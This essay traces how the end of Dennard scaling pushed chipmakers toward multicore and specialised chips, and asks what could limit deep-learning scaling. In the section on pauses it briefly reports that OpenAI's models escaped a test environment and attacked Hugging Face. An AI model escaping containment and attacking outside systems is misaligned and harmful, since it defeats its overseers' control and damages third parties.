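A transistor in a processor is a switch that lets current flow when the voltage on a control electrode, the gate, rises above a threshold. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink this switch without changing how it behaves. They divided all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by that factor. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same.

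Suppose the factor is 1.4, roughly the shrink from one generation of chips to the next. Each transistor takes up half the area, because 1.4 squared is about 2. It switches 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit on the chip, so the whole chip uses the same power as before and is no harder to cool.

The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

$$P = NCV^2f,$$

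where $N$ is the number of transistors, $C$ the capacitance of each (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ the supply voltage and $f$ the switching speed. The table shows how these quantities change in one generation if the voltage falls with size, and if it doesn't. It follows a 2011 article about GreenDroid, an experimental phone processor, from which Butler (2013) reproduces a page in *Dark Silicon*.

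| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | No change |
| Power of the whole chip | No change | × 2 |

If the voltage stays fixed, each new transistor uses as much power as its predecessor in half the space, so power density doubles. A 100-watt chip would become a 200-watt chip after one generation and an 800-watt chip after three, with the same surface area for removing the heat.

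### Why the voltage stopped falling

Designers can lower the supply voltage only so far before they also have to lower the threshold, or the transistors will switch slowly and unreliably. But a transistor below its threshold is not completely off. The current that leaks through it is roughly proportional to

$$10^{-V_t/s},$$

where $V_t$ is the threshold voltage and $s$ is the change in voltage that alters the current tenfold. If $s$ is 0.1 volts, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts makes the leakage a hundred times larger. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because $s$ depends mainly on temperature.

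Dennard and his colleagues knew this in 1974. They tested their rules by comparing transistors that differed fivefold in size, and the rules held well except below the threshold voltage. Cooling the chip in proportion to the shrinking would fix the problem in principle. But after one generation, a chip that had run at 27 °C would have had to run at about −59 °C, and the cold would have upset the other rules. They concluded that designers would have to accept the leakage. They were concerned mainly about memory chips, which lose their data if too much charge leaks away.

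Leakage was small enough to tolerate for about three decades, but by the early 2000s it was using a good deal of power. The thinnest parts of a transistor were five or six layers of atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report, and current escaped through them even when the transistor was off.

*The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) reports that the number of transistors on a chip had grown tenfold in a decade while the supply voltage had fallen by only 30%. Under Dennard's rules, the voltage should have fallen by 68%. If designers had also raised switching speeds as much as the rules allowed, a full chip's power consumption would have risen about fivefold.

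### Intel changes course

On 7 May 2004, Intel said it had dropped Tejas, the next version of its Pentium 4 processor, and Jayhawk, a similar server chip. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel would instead ship chips with two processing units, or cores, for desktop and notebook computers in 2005. This brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

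Intel's explanations did not quite agree. Its spokesman Bill Kircos told reporters that the decision had nothing to do with engineering difficulties and that dual-core chips made more business sense, IT World Canada reported. But according to the New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), Intel publicly acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall" and was disbanding one of its most advanced design groups. Both accounts could be partly true, since Intel might have been able to manufacture Tejas even though few people would have wanted a chip that hot.

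Other companies had already started putting several cores on a chip. At a conference in September 2004, an Intel speaker called parallel computing on multi-core chips one of two turning points for the industry, according to Intel's *Keynote Transcript*. The other was WiMAX, a wireless standard that later lost to competitors, so the announcement alone would have been poor evidence of a lasting change.

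Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. If a designer lowers both the voltage and the switching speed of a core by 20%, its power falls to $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of what it was. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

Chipmakers could still shrink transistors after Dennard scaling ended. After 2005, they kept adding transistors but ran many of them slowly or left them idle. They also introduced new materials and transistor shapes, which Intel's Mark Bohr listed in a retrospective on Dennard's paper that Rambus quotes. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law depended on Dennard's rules, since a chip would otherwise melt as it gained transistors, but this applies to a chip that runs all its transistors at full speed. In Dosi's terms, the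 trajectory of rising clock speeds had ended, but the semiconductor paradigm continued.

### The limits of many cores

Programmers used to be able to speed up a slow program by waiting for the next processor. But a program written as a single sequence of steps gained almost nothing from a second core, so programmers now had to divide its work into parts that could run at the same time.

Some work can't be divided, because one step needs the result of another. The computer architect Gene Amdahl had pointed out in 1967 how much this matters. If a share $f$ of a program's running time can be spread over $n$ cores and the rest can't, the program runs faster by a factor of

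$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}.$$

If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel, 16 cores speed it up by a factor of $1/(0.05+0.95/16)$, or about 9. With 32 cores, the factor rises only to about 12.5. No number of cores could make the program more than 20 times faster, because the other 5% of the work would still take just as long. If only half the work can run in parallel, the limit is a factor of 2.

The formula assumes that people run the same program on the same problem. With more cores they may choose a larger problem, which often contains more parallel work. A larger neural network, for example, consists mostly of larger matrix multiplications. The end of Dennard scaling therefore did far less harm to neural networks than to most other software, and it probably encouraged chipmakers to build highly parallel processors, which suited neural networks.

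### Dark silicon

In 2011, several researchers warned that multiple cores would not solve the problem for long. Esmaeilzadeh defines "dark silicon" as the fraction of a chip that has to stay switched off because there isn't enough power for it (MIRI interview, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, 2013).

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how fast the best possible chip would run 12 parallel programs, using forecasts of future transistors, data on 152 existing processors and a model of chips with many cores. They estimated that 21% of the chip would have to be "dark", or powered off, with 22-nanometre transistors, which they expected within a year, and more than half with 8-nanometre transistors. They predicted an average speedup of 7.9 times by 2024, or 3.7 times with more cautious assumptions about transistors. Doubling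 performance in each of five generations would have given a speedup of 32 times.

Even when Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues let the chip use four times as much power, 8 of the 12 programs ran no more than 10 times faster, because they didn't have enough parallel work. By contrast, the best chip for a graphics program had 4,864 cores at 8 nanometres, and only 8% of it was dark.

The GreenDroid researchers were much more pessimistic. With a budget of 3 watts, they could run only 5% of a chip at full speed with 90-nanometre transistors, and 1.8% at 45 nanometres. Butler asks why the two estimates differ so much, and the power budget is probably much of the reason. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues allowed 125 watts for 111 square millimetres of cores, about 15 times as much power per square millimetre as the GreenDroid team allowed for a phone.

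The forecasts also depended on designers' choices. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) argued that designers could avoid dark silicon by running cores more slowly instead of switching some off. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought the multicore era might end as early as 2014. This was too pessimistic for servers, where each core can work on a different user's request and chipmakers have kept adding cores since.

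### How neural networks strained the chip trajectory

Designers can also do more with limited power by building circuits for particular tasks. The GreenDroid team planned 100 specialised cores and claimed they would use 11 times less energy, with no loss of performance. Since a phone needs only a few of these cores at a time, the rest can stay switched off. Google made a similar choice on a much larger scale. The New York Times' *Chips Off the Old Block* describes data centres in which most servers still use a conventional processor, but large banks of custom chips run speech recognition and other AI.

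*On the Basis of Brain*, by the economists Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020), uses Dosi's theory to explain this change. It judges chips by speed, energy efficiency and flexibility, meaning the range of software a chip can run. Until about 2010, designers could make chips faster and more efficient without losing flexibility, just by shrinking the transistors. As that became harder, neural networks brought demands that conventional processors met poorly.

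A conventional processor can follow any list of instructions, but it keeps moving data to and from memory, which takes time and energy. A neural network needs little of this flexibility because it repeats the same few operations on huge amounts of data. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) passes numbers directly from one arithmetic unit to the next without returning each intermediate result to memory. It is faster and more efficient than a conventional processor at these operations, but it can do little else.

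Prytkova and Vannuccini use a simple model of the trade-off, in which a chip's value is its performance per watt multiplied by the share of software it can run. In one of their invented examples, a conventional chip can run 93% of software and a specialised chip 14.5%, so the specialised chip must do 6.4 times as much work per watt to be worth as much. If programmers then write twice as much software for the specialised chip, and it becomes able to run twice as large a share of the software written for the conventional chip, it can run 28% of all software while the conventional chip can run 86%. It then needs to do only 3.1 times as much work per watt. A specialised chip can therefore become more attractive without any gain in performance per watt.

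An earlier version of *On the basis of brain* (2022) considered two possible futures. Chipmakers might build a platform chip that combines several kinds of core, as Apple did with its M1, or the industry might split into separate markets with a dedicated chip for each. Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon were already moving towards dedicated chips. The published version still treats flexibility rather than speed as the central challenge for designers.

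Spending on AI has grown enormously since 2020, which makes the dedicated chip more plausible. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 were more than a hundred times Hooker's highest estimate of the cost of developing a chip. But specialised chips still work alongside conventional processors, and Prytkova and Vannuccini regard the two as complements.

Their patent evidence is harder to interpret. They counted 786 patent families on the newer kind of architecture between 2014 and 2016 and 405 on the conventional kind. But the patent class they used for the newer kind also covers methods of training neural networks, so some of the 786 may have little to do with chips.

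### A comparison with reasoning models

Clock speeds rose very slowly after the mid-2000s, and chipmakers used their extra transistors to add more cores. By OpenAI's measurements, its models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the company improved them through reinforcement learning and longer answers. In both cases, engineers put a growing resource to a new use when the old use brought smaller gains.

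However, chip designers could not return to Dennard's rules, whereas OpenAI later went back to improving its pretraining. OpenAI's earlier pause may therefore partly reflect a decision to work on something else.

The new methods also suited some tasks better than others. Extra cores help when a program can divide its work, and reinforcement learning helps most when a program can check the answer. Amdahl's reasoning applies here too. Suppose 60% of a model's mistakes are on problems with checkable answers. Even if longer reasoning removed all of them, the other 40% would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of only 2.5. But training on checkable problems may also help with other kinds, just as programmers sometimes find a way to divide work that had seemed indivisible.

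Amdahl's law also applies directly to reasoning models. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If it writes 10,000 tokens at 100 per second, the user waits 100 seconds. Adding chips can shorten the wait only by making each token faster. Developers can instead have the model write many answers at once and take the most common one, as OpenAI did with 64 answers from o1. With enough chips, the 64 answers take about as long as one, but they use 64 times as much computation.

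Both changes burden users. Programmers had to rewrite their software for multicore chips, which was difficult, but they only had to do it once for each program. With a reasoning model, someone has to pay for the extra tokens every time it answers. Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long this expense will last, but neither argument depends on an analogy with processors. Similar burdens also wouldn't show that the two technologies had met the same kind of limit.

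### Where the comparison fails

Dennard's rules come from the physics of the transistor. An engineer can derive what happens to current, speed and power when the transistor shrinks, and why leakage grows when the threshold voltage falls. No manufacturer can avoid the resulting limit by hiring better designers or building a larger factory.

Nobody has derived an equivalent limit for deep learning. Researchers fit scaling laws to the results of training runs and disagree about why the laws work. The lowest loss these formulas predict is also an estimate, and a model can become more useful without getting closer to it. A shortage of new text is a limit on supply, and developers may be able to ease it with better data or methods that need less text.

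The derivation was also of limited use for predicting when the scaling rules would fail. Dennard and his colleagues published their warning about leakage thirty years before Intel cancelled Tejas, a chip it had still planned to release in 2005. The physics showed which part of the rules would fail, but the date also depended on how much heat customers would accept and how well engineers could control the leakage. With deep learning, researchers don't yet know which quantity, if any, will limit scaling as the threshold voltage did for transistors.

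## What could end the scaling of deep learning?

Dennard and his colleagues could derive the transistor's limit from physics. With deep learning, people have had to judge from results whether a limit was near, and they have announced one several times. Such announcements are hard to check unless the people making them specify a cause and its observable effects.

### Walls announced in 2022 and 2024

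In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws were patterns that might not last, and that larger language models still made things up and failed in unusual cases. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that.

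In November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg described similar disappointments at other developers. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and its benchmark scores were at least as high as expected from its extra pretraining compute. Developers were looking beyond pretraining, as the press had reported, but progress did not slow, at least on Epoch AI's index, which kept rising through September 2026.

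These failed predictions are weaker evidence for scaling than they seem. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that public opinion swings between thinking AI has hit a wall and excitement about breakthroughs, while AI's abilities improve smoothly. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, replied that Amodei was reinterpreting scaling laws much as people reinterpreted Moore's law "to ensure its survival". Lockwood's objection has merit, because Kaplan and colleagues predicted only loss, from model size, data and training compute. A claim about abilities in general can hold through a slow stretch in pretraining, because gains from reinforcement learning also count. Marcus can also reply that many recent models run code and use other symbolic tools, which is closer to what he recommended than a larger network alone.

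### Running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public text people have written. Its 2024 revision starts from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which comes to about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each number gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

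Villalobos and colleagues think that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use after duplicates are removed. But developers can train on the same text several times, which can be as useful as having three to five times more text. These adjustments nearly cancel out and leave about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would take 15 trillion to about 500 trillion. The paper's own projection puts the median date at which one training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 20 trillion parameters, and training it would take

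$$6\times(2\times10^{13})\times(4\times10^{14}) = 4.8\times10^{28}$$

operations, about 160,000 times as many as GPT-3. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would reach the limit about a year earlier.

The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but researchers then found that well-filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections. The period in which the new version predicts text will run out has now begun. Outsiders can't easily tell how close developers are to running out, because leading companies rarely publish the size of their datasets. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that a shortage of text was not holding the company back in 2026, since its models became much better at predicting text between GPT-5.3 and GPT-6.2.

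The corrected version of Hoffmann's formula makes the shortage look less important. With 400 trillion training tokens, the part of the loss due to limited training would be only about 0.01, compared with 0.07 for Chinchilla. Text would therefore run out about when adding more would barely lower the loss. This is a long extrapolation, and the floor itself is uncertain by 0.03, so the calculation can't rule out a useful gain from more text.

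Developers could also turn to other sources of data, though some are poor substitutes. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would add 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts might postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but Villalobos and colleagues say this would gravely violate privacy.

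Text from language models, called synthetic data, is far cheaper. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Repeated training on synthetic data can make a model's text more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics and coding. Villalobos and colleagues expect synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training to overcome the shortage.

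If a shortage of text were the main limit, more compute would lower the loss by less than the formula predicts, and adding new human-written text would restore the expected gain. A developer could test this by leaving part of its text out of one training run and including it in another.

### Errors that persist

Marcus's complaint about reliability is still partly true. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was reliable only on tasks far shorter than those it could finish half the time. Critics attribute such failures to deep learning itself, because a network learns statistical patterns and may have no reliable model of the world to check its work against. But more training might keep reducing the failures, though slowly.

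Tracking the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time. If the failure rate has no floor and halves with each tenfold increase in compute, it falls to 15% and then 7.5%. If the method cannot eliminate 10 percentage points of the failures and only the rest halve, the rate falls to 20% and then 15%. After two tenfold increases, the difference is large enough to measure.

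A floor in one company's results could come from its own mistakes, so it would suggest a limit of deep learning only if several developers reached the same one. The test's own answers would also have to be correct. Faulty questions in the first version of FrontierMath's hardest problems might have looked like such a limit. The near-perfect score on the corrected version makes a high floor unlikely for problems with checkable answers, but it is weak evidence about long tasks in which a mistake may go unnoticed.

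### Electricity, chips and money

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of about $2\times10^{29}$ operations would be feasible by 2030, if a developer was willing to pay for it. The resulting model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch AI expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

Completing the run that would exhaust the supply of text in 100 days would take about 20 gigawatts with Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. That is roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. The run requires $5\times10^{28}$ operations, or about $5.8\times10^{21}$ a second. An H100 does perhaps $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run would need more than 14 million of them. Chips that do four times as much work per watt would reduce the power needed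 to 5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI asked whether training compute could continue to grow about fourfold a year, and so far it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth at fivefold a year. But three more years at that rate would require training runs 125 times as large, so growth up to 2026 doesn't show whether power stations, chip factories and memory makers can keep up until 2030.

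If the supply of computing power couldn't keep up with demand, one would expect it to become more expensive and developers with money to wait for capacity. There is some sign that it is becoming more expensive. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a Citadel Securities chart in which the cost of computing power rises while the price of tokens falls. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in computation, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

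Funding is under more strain. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), companies issued more than \$500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The largest technology companies accounted for \$279 billion, over two and a half times their total for 2025. In three months, the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of default (the credit spread) rose by 5.57 percentage points for the data-centre company CoreWeave and 1.78 points for Oracle. On \$10 billion of new debt, an extra 5.57 points would add \$557 million a year in interest.

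Lenders are distinguishing between companies with steady cash flow and those that depend on outside finance. OpenAI is in the second group, and its expected cash burn for 2026 is about 80% higher than it had forecast. Anthropic is less constrained because it raised \$81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026.

If capital became expensive, developers would probably cut training before they cut service to customers. In the first half of 2026, 27% of Anthropic's computing costs went on serving paying users. The remaining \$6.5 billion or so went on training, research, free users and other purposes. A company short of money could cut this spending without losing much immediate revenue. Capital would be the binding limit on scaling if developers cancelled large runs for lack of funds while their own scaling laws still predicted a worthwhile gain. A fall in share prices alone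 would not show this. Moggi distinguishes lasting technological change from financial overshooting, and both can happen at once.

### Pauses and rules

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its models had escaped a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

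At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others.

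Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay matters much less for the long-run trajectory. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows by about 20% in six weeks, and Epoch AI's index rises by less than two points. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

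Binding rules could do more. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's earlier call for a voluntary slowdown, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

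The choice of measure could change the direction of the trajectory as well as its speed. Because models can become much more capable while their perplexity barely changes, a limit based mainly on perplexity would restrain pretraining and encourage developers to work more on reinforcement learning and longer answers. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which might prevent this shift.

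A regulatory limit would be visible if the largest training runs stopped growing for a year or more while companies still had the chips and money to enlarge them. The pauses of 2026 have been too short to show such a limit.

### What customers will pay

Airliners stopped getting faster partly because extra speed was not worth its price, and something similar could happen with language models. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which cheaper models with downloadable parameters accounted for more than a third of business token use, up from 23% a year earlier. Respondents expected that share to reach 41% within 12 months. Microsoft and Meta have also replaced some of their internal use of Claude with their own systems.

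OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend a combined \$1.3 trillion on computing power and data centres by the end of 2030, so they need customers to keep paying for the best models. If chips improved only at the pace of Moore's law, spending on training would have to rise about 3.5-fold a year to sustain the recent growth in compute. Revenue would have to grow about 37% a quarter to keep up. Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed but was still faster than that in the third quarter of 2026. If it fell below 37%, training would take a growing share of revenue unless compute became cheaper faster or investors covered the difference.

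Revenue growth could slow for several reasons, including competition and lower prices. If a clearly better model came out and customers neither paid more for it nor used it much more, that would be better evidence that they had stopped rewarding progress. Even then, customers who chose cheaper models would still be using neural networks, so they would reduce the money for scaling without turning to another paradigm.

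### Rival programmes

Yann LeCun thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. His alternative is a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop and can use its predictions to plan. The network doesn't predict every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. It turns the visible part $x$ and the hidden part $y$ into lists of numbers and learns to reduce the difference

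$$\lvert g(E(x))-\bar{E}(y)\rvert.$$

The network $E$ encodes the video, and $g$ predicts the encoding of the hidden part. The second encoder, $\bar{E}$, is a slowly updated copy of $E$. Without this or a similar safeguard, the network could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same encoding.

The best-known result of LeCun's work on world models is probably V-JEPA 2, which he and colleagues at Meta released in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robots. Robot arms using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new surroundings, with a success rate of 65% to 80% according to Meta. This is notable for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple and short.

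Investors have put about a billion dollars into each of LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. Each investment is only about a ninth of what Anthropic spent on computing in six months. If either company succeeded, language models might lose their lead, but the leading system would still be a deep network whose developers adjusted its parameters to reduce an error or increase a reward. By the four signs, that change looks more like a new trajectory than a new paradigm. Unreasonable Labs, which uses explicit rules, would depart further from deep learning, but it has far less money.

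A serious rival might do poorly on the usual tests at first. Jets were worse than propellers at the speeds that mattered in the 1920s, so it makes sense to watch tasks that language models do badly, such as handling objects. It would be stronger evidence if the rival improved faster with compute than the established method, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM. Developers could then estimate when the rival would overtake the established method, even if it was still behind.

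### When AI does the research

A limit arrives later if researchers find improvements faster, and AI systems now help them do so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with employees. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the pace without that assistance would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

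The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers mostly tasks with checkable answers. Outsiders can't examine the case properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

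Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

Faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, considers a limit similar to Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before. Even instant coding could then only double their output. If they write ten times as much code, much of it is probably code they would not have thought worth writing before.

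Still, a modest acceleration in efficiency gains could keep the trajectory going after budgets stopped growing. With constant budgets, effective compute would grow about 3.8-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold. If AI assistance doubled the rate of efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale, from 2.7-fold to 7.3-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 10-fold a year. This calculation is optimistic if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many efficiency gains appear only in larger runs.

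AI assistance could also change which ideas researchers try. They neglect some designs because a fair test would take months of work, and software that can write and run the test makes it easier to try ideas that are unlikely to work. But each experiment still needs computation. If ideas become plentiful while chips stay scarce, researchers may favour methods that show a gain in a small, quick run and miss those that work well only at scale. AI systems trained on the existing literature may also suggest more of what it already contains.

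METR found that AI still mainly assists research at Anthropic rather than contributing fully autonomously, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. People therefore still choose the direction. Anthropic has begun to restrict this feedback by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The search heuristics would stay the same if AI only sped up coding within the usual designs, but would change if AI systems began to choose which designs to test and developers adopted some that their own researchers would have rejected.
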